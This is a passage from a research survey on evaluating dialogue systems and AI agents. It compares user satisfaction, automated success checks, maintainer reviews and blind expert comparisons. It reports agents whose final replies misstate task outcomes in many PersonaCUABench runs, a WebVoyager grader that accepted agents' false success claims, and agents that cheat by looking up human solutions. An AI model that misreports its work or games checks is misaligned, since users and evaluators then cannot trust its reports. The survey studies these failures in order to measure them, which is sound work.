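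Litman and Pan then used PARADISE, the regression method described earlier, to find out which measures predicted satisfaction:

Satisfaction = 0.45·N(recognition) + 0.33·N(task success) − 0.14·N(elapsed time)

Recognition is how accurately TOOT understood the caller. All three measures are on the same scale, so their weights can be compared, and recognition counted for about three times as much as time. The formula accounted for 55% of the variance in satisfaction. Litman and Pan took the small weight on time as a reason to doubt the common assumption that efficiency is central to performance.

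The formula left 45% of the variance in satisfaction unexplained, and even the 55% it explained is probably an overestimate. Three of the eight survey questions were about whether the system had understood the caller, whether the schedule was easy to find, and how often the system was slow to reply. Part of the satisfaction score is therefore the caller's opinion of the same things that the formula uses as predictors. Litman and Pan also measured the fit on the same 80 calls that they had used to set the weights.

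### Using the formula on other systems and other people

A company would like to fit the weights once and reuse them. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000), in *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Performance*, found that their models generalised well across two telephone systems. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, describe a larger test from the same year, with 544 dialogues. A formula fitted to ELVIS, a system for reading email by phone, accounted for 55% of the variance in satisfaction with TOOT, the same share as a formula fitted to TOOT itself. It accounted for 36% of the variance for ANNIE, a system for voice dialling and messages.

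Changing the users reduced predictive accuracy more. A formula fitted to novices accounted for only 4% of the variance among experienced users of ANNIE. Perhaps experienced callers already knew how to phrase requests so that the system could recognize them, and recognition errors therefore no longer distinguished their good calls from their bad ones.

Redesigning a system can also replace all the predictors of user satisfaction. Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), studied two versions of a telephone weather service, with 76 and 68 users. In both, a hidden person interpreted the callers' speech, which removed most recognition errors. With the first version, the strongest predictor of dissatisfaction was how often the service replied that it had no data. The second version steered callers towards forecasts it did have, and the number of those replies no longer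 predicted satisfaction. The predictors were instead how often the service checked earlier information, how long tasks took, and task success. The two formulas had no predictor in common. After Hajdinjak and Mihelič dropped about a tenth of the observations as outliers, the first formula explained 58% of the variance in satisfaction and the second explained 26%.

This study also shows why a small weight is easy to misread. Average task success, measured by kappa, was 0.94 in one experiment and 0.98 in the other. A measure that hardly varies can't explain much of the difference in users' satisfaction, even if they care about it strongly.

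Predicting an average rating is much easier than predicting one person's. *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments* (Engelbrecht and Möller, 2007) fitted formulas to users' ratings of a smart-home system and a restaurant guide, then predicted each user's ratings with a formula fitted to everyone else's. The share of variance explained fell from 58% to 20% for the smart home and from 47% to 24% for the restaurant guide. But averaging the predictions at each level of speech recognition accuracy led to the same practical conclusions as the real ratings. For the smart home, both sets of averages dropped sharply when the system recognised fewer than 73% of words.

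That helps a team comparing settings of one product, which needs only average satisfaction, not each customer's. It is less helpful for a new product, because a test that leaves out one user still has plenty of data from the same system. In *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts* (2010), Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller tried to improve predictions across systems by combining models trained on three sets of dialogues. Their combined predictions mostly had correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 with the ratings, which they considered too low for practical use.

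The main weakness of these old systems was mishearing users, so their weights are not suitable for an agent that reads typed requests and edits files. But evaluators probably still need to refit and retest for each new system and group of users, since this was necessary even between systems much more alike than today's agents.

### How long people are willing to wait

TOOT's small weight for elapsed time came from calls that differed in many ways besides their length. More recent experiments vary the wait directly, and their results conflict on whether faster is better.

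People want quick replies when they talk with a virtual character. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that 31 of 54 participants preferred the characters that answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 least liked those that answered after 6.5 seconds. Longer delays also made the characters seem less competent and participants less willing to talk to them again.

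A very short wait can lower people's ratings of an assistant's written work. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a GPT-4o assistant that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word. After that, the text appeared at the same pace for everyone. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Some who noticed a delay said they took it as a sign that the AI was thinking.

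These differences are about a third of a point or less, and neither the other five ratings, including clarity and trust, nor the number of prompts people sent changed detectably with the wait. Still, the thoughtfulness rating rose between 2 and 9 seconds and then stayed flat, which fits poorly with a formula like TOOT's that subtracts the same amount for every extra second.

Watching an answer appear may matter more to users than how long it takes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors question two anonymous models and can vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer instead of generating a new one, choosing between them at random. New answers appeared gradually, taking a median of 4.3 seconds, while replayed answers filled their side of the screen in a median of 0.3 seconds.

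Visitors disliked replayed answers, which appeared all at once instead of gradually. Among 265 texts that received votes in both forms, texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they were replayed. Visitors also called the same words superficial or incorrect more often in replays. Part of the difference came from the contrast with a rival answer that was still appearing, but replays drew fewer thumbs-up even when both answers were replays.

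Among answers that appeared gradually on the screen, slower ones had no detectable advantage in the votes. Chen and colleagues used delays caused by busy servers to separate the effect of waiting from that of question difficulty. The delays made visitors less likely to continue, an effect that an evaluator looking only at votes would have missed. Each doubling of the time for the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 22%.

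All three experiments used conversational systems that answer within seconds, whereas an agent may work for several minutes. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday and making slides. Some participants wanted only the finished result. Others wanted updates so they could monitor the work, but found the agents' long, uniform logs hard to read. These differences suggest that one display won't suit everybody, but the study did not vary the logs, so it does not measure how much a better progress display would raise satisfaction.

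### Measured time and estimated time

People can also be wrong about whether an AI system saved them time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had sped them up by about 20%.

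METR (2025) considered the poor estimates a much more robust finding than the slowdown, and the follow-up suggests this emphasis was right. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

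Both intervals include a possible slowdown, but both estimates probably understate the speedup. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks, and METR thinks these may be the developers and tasks that AI helps most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that this kind of trial has become unreliable for measuring the size of the speedup. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, rightly objects to posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain.

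The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. The gap between measured and estimated times matters more for evaluating agents, because even experts working on their own software can mistake a slowdown for a speedup when a survey asks "Did the agent save you time?" METR remains wary of the very high speedups that some developers in the follow-up report. Developers may have good reasons to prefer working with an agent, including less tedium, but only a timed comparison can establish whether the work went faster.

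### Two scores for the same run

Finding where success and satisfaction differ requires measuring both on the same run. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a web browser. It takes 74 tasks from existing benchmarks and has a language model play 44 different people, such as a retired person with a modest income or a manager with a deadline. The simulated user puts the task in its own words, answers the agent's questions, and then rates its satisfaction from 1 to 5. Separate graders score the result against the original task.

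The two scores often disagreed. Of the 646 runs in which the agent fully completed the task with these simulated users, only 62.7% got the top satisfaction rating, and 25.9% got 3 or lower. When the agent received the original instruction word for word, 84.1% of fully successful runs got the top rating and 9.5% got 3 or lower. The simulated users also believed the task was done in many of the failed runs.

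One model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played every user and gave all the ratings, which Li and colleagues say cannot replace feedback from real users. They cite a study that replaced simulated users with 451 people and found that the simulated users were wordier, more polite and more complete in their opening requests. Some of the gap between 62.7% and 84.1% may also reflect a different kind of rater, because the model had no personal profile when it gave the ratings for the original instructions. The benchmark can show how the two scores differ, and researchers can trace the cause in each record, but its percentages do not estimate how often human customers would be unhappy.

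On tasks that changed something, such as sending an email or booking a stay, the simulated user gave a second rating after seeing what had changed on the site. The same procedure would help with real customers, because comparing the two ratings with the check narrows down why they disagree:

| Success check | User before seeing the records | User after seeing the records | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
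| Pass | Dissatisfied | Still dissatisfied | The user values something the check does not measure |
| Fail | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | The user could not see the failure |
| Fail | Satisfied | Still satisfied | The check may encode the wrong goal |

### The user values something unmeasured

A run can meet every criterion in a check and still be unpleasant or of little use. In one *PersonaCUABench* run, a busy user asked for a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one-free offers. The agent suggested pork chops or steak, with bacon or sausage. The run met three of the four criteria, but the user rated it 2 out of 5 and complained about the list of options, which still left them to choose the dinner.

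Real users make similar complaints. One participant in the study by Shome and colleagues asked for slides about bats and got a deck with many photographs and little text, but didn't know enough about bats to present it. Another was unhappy that an agent planning a holiday never asked about the number of beds or the view. Others wanted a pause or stop button, a need that evaluators would miss if they checked only the finished work.

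Control may also explain an odd result from TOOT. Among callers who began with the most cautious settings, those who could change strategy had worse recognition than those who could not (83% against 88%), but were at least as likely to say they would use the system again. Litman and Pan speculate that callers accepted a few more errors in exchange for a sense of control. This is plausible, but with five callers in each group it is only a guess.

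Once evaluators know what users care about, they can turn some of it into rubric items, such as "the slides contain enough text for a non-expert to present". The rubric won't cover the rest, which is a reason to keep collecting satisfaction ratings even when the success rate is high.

### The user cannot see the failure

In *PersonaCUABench*, simulated users judged 800 failed runs on tasks that involved changing something on a site. When the agent delivered its result, they judged 56% of the runs complete. After they saw what had changed on the site, they judged 27% complete. A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat would have recorded the first figure.

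The agent's own report is one cause. Li and colleagues examined runs that scored lower than the same model had on the original instruction. The final reply misstated the outcome in 26% of these runs on tasks that changed something on a site, and in 45% on tasks that asked only for information. Excluding runs in which the user had asked the agent to stop early left 205 on the tasks that changed something. Among these, users judged the task done in 55% of the runs where the reply was wrong about the outcome and 41% of the runs where it wasn't. Their average satisfaction was 3.47 and 3.13, respectively. These are correlations, and an agent that wrongly reports success may also have got further with the task.

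People miss failures even when the agent makes no false claim. In the study by Shome and colleagues, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users didn't notice anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," one said. Others blamed their own computers or mistakes.

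Participants were also generous when they knew that an agent had failed. Shome and colleagues describe them as charitable towards both agents even when tasks failed, and average usability scores ranged from 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task. None of the participants had used an agent before, so novelty may have raised the scores. The researchers had also picked tasks that they knew the agents could do. They did not report a success rate, so the study does not show how closely ratings follow success.

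Deriu and colleagues cite research in which laboratory participants forgot the requirements of their assigned task and so misjudged whether the system had met them. When users can't tell that a task has failed, a company should trust its database over their star ratings, or at least show them the result before asking for a rating.

### The check encodes the wrong goal

A success check sometimes fails a run that the user is right to approve. One *PersonaCUABench* task is to send a job offer on a copy of a freelancing website. The simulated user, an older person, wanted to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. An agent running on MiniMax M3 prepared the offer and stopped without sending it. The user rated the run 5 out of 5, but it failed the check, which required a sent offer.

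On tasks that changed something, 343 runs scored lower than the same model had on the original instruction. In 138 of them, the agent had stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a review, or wanted to take the last step personally. The simulated users judged 62% of those runs done. Choosing between agents by success rate would penalise the ones that waited for permission.

A fixed check can even lower an agent's score for asking a question. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask the user at least one question before acting, its completion score for the original instructions on these tasks fell from 0.583 to 0.472. They attribute the fall to the simulated user, which answered with constraints that weren't in the instruction. The agent was then following a different specification from the one used in the check.

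The same could happen with a cancellation. Suppose a customer asks to cancel her subscription, the agent tells her she can pause it for three months instead, and she gladly accepts. The agent would fail a check that looks for the word "cancelled" in the database. The company should change the check to also accept a pause if the trajectory shows that the customer chose it.

Customer satisfaction with runs that fail a check is not enough reason to change the check. Many customers would give five stars to an agent that skipped the identity check and cancelled their account immediately. But the identity check protects customers when a stranger tries to cancel their account, and in those cases the customer isn't the one filling in the survey.

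## The same work scored by automated tests and by human reviewers

Customers can't always see whether an agent did the job, so their ratings are a weak test of a programmatic check. A stronger test is to have someone who knows the work inspect it, then compare their judgment with the check's result. The natural reviewer for code is a maintainer of the project, while researchers usually train annotators to review web tasks.

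Comparisons between automated tests and human reviewers are clearest when both score the same outputs. If one study runs tests on one agent's work and another has people review a different agent's work, the results may differ because of the agents, the tasks or chance. When the outputs are the same, any gap in scores comes from the grading, including the reviewers' inconsistency.

Suppose the streaming company puts 100 cancellation runs through its database check, then has a support manager review all of them:

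| | Manager accepts | Manager rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check passes** | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| **Check fails** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The check and the manager disagree on 25 runs, even though their success rates are close, at 80% and 75%. If the manager is right, 15 of those runs are false passes and 10 are false failures. The gap between the two rates reflects only the difference between those numbers, because errors in opposite directions offset each other.

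### Eighteen issues, no mergeable patch

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR scored the same work by coding agents with automated tests and human review. It used 18 issues from two open-source projects that had featured in its productivity trial: 15 from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. An issue is a request for a fix or a new feature, and the agent responds with a patch, a set of changes to the code. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours.

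An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues. METR then ran the tests that the original developer had written for each issue and that the agent had not seen. The patches passed all the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

METR staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and asked whether the project could merge it (adopt it into the code) without substantial extra work. None of the 15 met that standard, including the four that had passed the tests. The reviewers looked for five kinds of problem:

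| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Two of the tasks did not need documentation. The tests measured core functionality, one of the five things the reviewers cared about. Problems with the other four were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed.

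In one task, the agent had to write a function that slices text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. Its function behaved like the human-written one and passed a thorough set of tests. But the agent had duplicated code already in the library, added needless checks on the inputs, and fallen short on tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

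That was the quickest repair among the four patches that passed. Those four needed about 26 minutes of repair on average, a third of the time the original developers had spent, while the average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. METR staff roughly estimated these times by comparing each patch with the human version. The estimates suggest that "not mergeable" often meant unfinished rather than useless.

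Four patches are too few to estimate how often patches that pass the tests are mergeable. Even if half of them were, a sample of four would include no mergeable patches about 6% of the time. The two projects are also large and strict, and a developer working alone might accept code that the projects' maintainers would send back.

### Asking the maintainers

The second study, which METR published in March 2026, is larger and uses the projects' own maintainers as reviewers. It draws on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to score patches for 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 agent patches for 95 of those issues. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

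The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they do in real reviews, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They knew that people had written some of the patches but weren't told which, though they might have guessed, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and the human patches were already part of the projects. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which in the August study had counted against every patch that passed the automated tests.

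After a correction for noisy reviewing, the models' average success rate was 24.2 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without that correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together imply that the average model solved about 58% of the issues according to the tests and, without the correction, about 23% according to the maintainers.

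Some of the rejections were about style, but the maintainers also found patches that didn't fix the issue or that broke other parts of the project. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also rejected more of its passing patches for faults in core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many issues went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

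The choice of grader may even change which model looks better. METR estimated the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 was ahead of Claude Opus 4 when graded by tests (39 minutes to 35) but behind when graded by maintainers (2 minutes to 4). METR trusts these estimates only as evidence that tests greatly overstate the length of task models can complete, so the reversal is only weak evidence that the ranking depends on the grader. It is consistent with METR's finding that GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

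### Correcting for reviewers who reject good work

A maintainer who rejects a patch may be mistaken, or may have different tastes from a colleague. To measure this, METR asked the maintainers to review 47 human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged, and they accepted only 68% of them.

Suppose an agent wrote patches exactly as good as those human ones. The tests would pass all of them, since every one of the human patches passes, and the maintainers would accept 68%. A direct comparison would show a gap of 32 points and seem to prove that the agent's work was worse than its test score, when it was as good as what the projects had shipped. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

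adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50% after dividing by the human baseline of 68%. The test scores stay the same because their human baseline is 100%.

An adjusted rate of 50% means that half of the agent's patches are mergeable only if maintainers reject good agent patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they accepted one bad patch in ten, a raw rate of 34% would mean that only about 41% of the patches were good (0.34 ≈ 0.41 × 0.68 + 0.59 × 0.10). The adjusted rate may also be too low. If maintainers recognised some of the human patches and approved them too readily, the true baseline is below 68% and the adjusted rate should be above 50%.

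The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. With a sample of that size, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. There is still a gap across that whole range, but METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty, so the 24.2-point estimate is less precise than its standard error suggests.

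Some of the 32% may not be noise, because the issues were old and the projects' standards may have changed since. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections seem to have been over finishing touches. The adjusted results were very similar when METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success.

### What the gap leaves open

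METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. The 31 patches were not a random sample, but a low rate of wrong rejections is plausible because people had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that rejected correct fixes. Unscreened tests may reject correct fixes more often.

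The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer as a reviewer, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between projects comes from the projects themselves and how much from the reviewers' strictness.

Test scores also rose faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 points a year, but this is only weak evidence that benchmarks increasingly exaggerate progress. The standard error is 5.5 points, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points when METR includes only models that led the field at their release, and the trend is reversed for scikit-learn.

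The most important practical limitation is that each agent had one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor usually submits a draft and revises it after reading the maintainer's comments, and the 47 human patches had already been through that process. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompts or a round of comments could fix many of the problems. A test score of 60% therefore does not mean that an agent can close 60% of a project's issues by itself, but the study did not measure how many it could close with a reviewer's help.

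METR's studies also end with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the closest evidence on newer models comes from a study with a different design. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human reviewer with a second set of tests, based on what maintainers had asked for in real code reviews. In one such review, a contributor to the Python library Pydantic had changed a public interface while adding a feature, and the reviewer asked for a version that would not break other people's code. An ordinary test would check only that the feature works, but a second test can check that the old interface still works too.

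He and colleagues built 303 repair tasks this way. Across four models, 644 patches passed the functional tests, but 221 of them, about a third, broke the reviewer's requirement. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, broke it in 67 of its 227 passing patches (29.5%). The agents had been told the requirement in advance. When the researchers left it out, GPT-5.5's share rose to about 45%.

This supports METR's suggestion that clearer instructions would close part of the gap. But the weaker models' success on the functional tests fell by 3.3 to 9.9 points when they had to meet the extra requirement.

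However, the one-third figure can't be used as a human rejection rate. He and colleagues kept only tasks where a natural fix could work and still break the requirement, which raises the figure. They also dropped review comments about documentation, formatting, naming and anything too vague to test, and METR's reviewers had complained about several of those.

For *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write down what they would require before merging a patch. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. These scores combine tests with the maintainers' other requirements, so they don't isolate the effect of the grader.

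One of their examples does isolate it. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new logging function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so the code would pass a test of behaviour. It failed the maintainer's criteria because the warning would split in two if anyone later changed where the function sends its text. Good engineers can disagree about whether that should block a merge.

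Cheating also complicates any comparison based on public code, because an agent can look up the solution and a reviewer who sees only the resulting patch would have no reason to reject it. METR had to discard runs that found the human patch, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revision of the benchmark that gives zero to runs flagged for looking up the solution.

### Web agents and valid work that checks reject

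Tests of code mostly err by letting through work that reviewers reject. Checks on web agents have often erred in the other direction.

For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts review 1,302 trajectories of agents performing tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and updating company records. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models. The tasks came from five existing benchmarks with their own scripted checks, so each trajectory had both a scripted verdict and a human one.

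When a check passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time. But the checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For every 100 successes identified by the experts, the checks passed 56, missed 44 and added about 11 false passes. This gave a total of about 67 successes, because the false passes offset some of the misses.

A typical false failure came from the question of which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent could answer in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park and still fail, because the check accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park", the one form of the right answer its writer had thought of.

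Such failures would matter less if they hit every agent equally. On WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, they did not:

| Model | Success rate by experts | Success rate by scripted checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The checks lowered Claude's score by 24 points and Qwen's by less than 4. They also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. A buyer who knew the checks were strict but still trusted their ranking would have wrongly picked Qwen over GPT-4o.

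Checks can also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, re-examined 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier collection for web agents, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions because websites had changed. They therefore had people judge the runs in their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, in which six agents attempted 300 tasks on 136 live websites. At least two annotators reviewed each run, and a third settled disagreements.

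OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%, while the other four agents succeeded on about 30%. Some web agents had previously been reported to succeed on nearly 90% of tasks in a different benchmark, WebVoyager. Both the grader and the tasks differed between the two benchmarks, so the drop can't be attributed to the grader alone. WebVoyager's grader was a language model that often accepted an agent's false account of what it had done. But a crude agent that could only search Google and open a result also solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and only 22% of a sample of the new ones. A paired design avoids this ambiguity because both methods score the same work.

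### When the human verdict is the doubtful one

In all of these figures, the human verdict counts as correct, but human reviewers can disagree. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), at least two outside annotators judged each of 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks. They agreed only moderately on whether the agent had succeeded, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57.

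After the annotators saw the verdict and reasoning of a language-model grader, they changed 16.6% of their judgements, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues take this to mean that the annotators had missed failures the first time, which is likely in a long series of screenshots. Some annotators may also have deferred to a confident explanation, and the study has no third verdict to distinguish corrected mistakes from deference.

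Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 runs that the experts in AgentRewardBench had marked as successful, and judged eight of them to be failures. If that held for the whole collection, some of the scripts' apparent false failures would be correct, and the scripts would be less strict than they seem.

Thirty runs are too few to settle this dispute, which may be partly over definitions. Rosset and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent buys the right product but adds a warranty nobody asked for, while Lù and colleagues recorded unwanted side effects separately from success. Both policies are reasonable, but an evaluator has to choose one before calling a verdict false.

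Side effects are one reason to use human review even when a script exists. A script that inspects one spreadsheet will not detect that the agent deleted the file next to it. OSWorld's desktop tasks come with scripted checks, but *CUARewardBench* (2025) still had annotators judge runs on those tasks and told them to look for unintended changes to the computer.

### Checks that a model writes

Writing a check for every task by hand is slow, so researchers now have language models write them. These checks make the same two kinds of error as handwritten ones. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports that generated checks passed 16.9% of failed runs on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, and 25.9% on OSWorld, but were more accurate overall than a model that judged the runs visually. A system that explored the application before writing its checks cut the OSWorld figure to 13.9%, but gave a verdict on only 78%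 of the runs.

*VerifierBench* (2026) examined why generated checks reject valid work. It traced 119 wrongful failures, from 16 checks, to requirements the task had never stated. Some checks rejected a permitted way of writing the answer. Others rejected tool calls that the user had authorised, or did not account for lookup tools the agent was allowed to use. The researchers chose these cases for study, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

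The models had tested their checks before submitting them. For half of the 16 checks, though, they tried only solutions of the kind the check already allowed, so the tests could not expose the mistake. Human authors can make the same error in testing.

Lu and colleagues at Cognition deal with this by having each task's author test the grading in two ways. The author first tries to get a passing score with deliberately wrong or incomplete work, then writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one and checks whether it fails. The agent's false "All done!" and the customer's choice of a pause would be good tests of the cancellation check.

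## Blind comparisons by experts and users

Evaluators can't use a script to judge the quality of a market report or a slide deck, as they can to confirm a cancellation. Instead, they often show a judge two results, hide which agent produced each, and ask which is better. The judge may be a professional in the field or the person who set the task. With enough of these choices, evaluators can calculate a win rate or a rating for each agent.

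### From votes to a rating

A win rate is the share of its comparisons that an agent won. It can mislead when some agents faced weaker opponents than others. Suppose the streaming company has three agents write reports on why customers leave, and its managers vote on pairs of reports. Agent A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 240 of 300, and A beats C in 12 of 14. B has the highest win rate, 70%, because it mostly faced the weakest agent. A has a win rate of only 63%, although it beat B in most of their comparisons.

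The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each agent a positive strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A program then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. In this example, strengths of 6 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C fit exactly. With these strengths, A should beat B 6 times in 10, B should beat C 4 times in 5, and A should beat C 6 times in 7, or 12 in 14. Only the ratios matter, so 12, 8 and 2 would fit equally well.

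Most leaderboards convert the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which compares agents that build browser games, instead reports the expected win rate against an average opponent. Here are all the measures for the three agents, with the average rating set at 1,500:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
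|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 72 of 114 | 280 of 400 | 62 of 314 |
| Raw win rate | 63% | 70% | 20% |
| Bradley–Terry strength | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Elo-style rating | 1,627 | 1,557 | 1,316 |
| Expected win rate against an average opponent | 73% | 60% | 17% |

Real votes never fit this neatly. If A usually beat B, B usually beat C, and C usually beat A, no set of strengths could reproduce the results, because the model places all the agents on a single line. An agent that has won every comparison is also a problem because its best-fitting strength is infinite. A common remedy is to add a small penalty on extreme strengths.

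Some arenas adjust the two agents' ratings after every vote, as chess ratings are adjusted after every game. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for agents that operate a computer. The arena shows voters these running ratings but publishes ratings refitted from all the votes. The running ratings depend on the order of the votes and can't account for a vote that someone later withdraws.

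### What a rating leaves out

A rating based on blind comparisons doesn't show whether any of the results was good enough to use. Managers comparing three reports could cast the same votes even if all three were too poor to send to the board.

Some arenas let voters say that both results are bad, but the ratings usually lose this information. *3D GameDev Arena* counts a "both bad" vote as half a win for each side, the same as a tie between two excellent games. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) ignored such votes because they wanted to measure partial progress when both agents failed. Arenas could easily publish the share of "both bad" votes beside their ratings, and buyers would learn a lot from it.

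A rating also measures how consistently people prefer one agent, not how much better it is. If two agents' reports differ only in layout and every manager slightly prefers agent A's, A wins every vote.

Including human work in the comparisons gives the ratings a fixed reference point. Two large evaluations do this, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

### GDPval: professionals judging their own field

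OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and released 220 of them. One task is to draw up a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing the position of every microphone and monitor, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. For the 220 open tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled deliverables from models and a human professional, and wrote down the reasons for their judgements.

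Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which comes to 1,980 comparisons and roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model.

The main figure is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with the professional's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these figures include ties, experts may have preferred GPT-5.5's work in fewer than 84.9% of comparisons.

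OpenAI's later announcements drop the comparison with professionals. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports only Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs, and the results tables in *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval figure. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The error margins are about 26 points either way, so the three are effectively tied.

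Artificial Analysis fixes another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 as the reference point for these ratings, which have no human baseline. Opus 5.5's rating implies that it would beat DeepSeek's model about 82% of the time, but doesn't show how often it would match a professional.

Work that loses to a human professional's can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate GPT-5 deliverables that had lost such comparisons. The experts most often rated the work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

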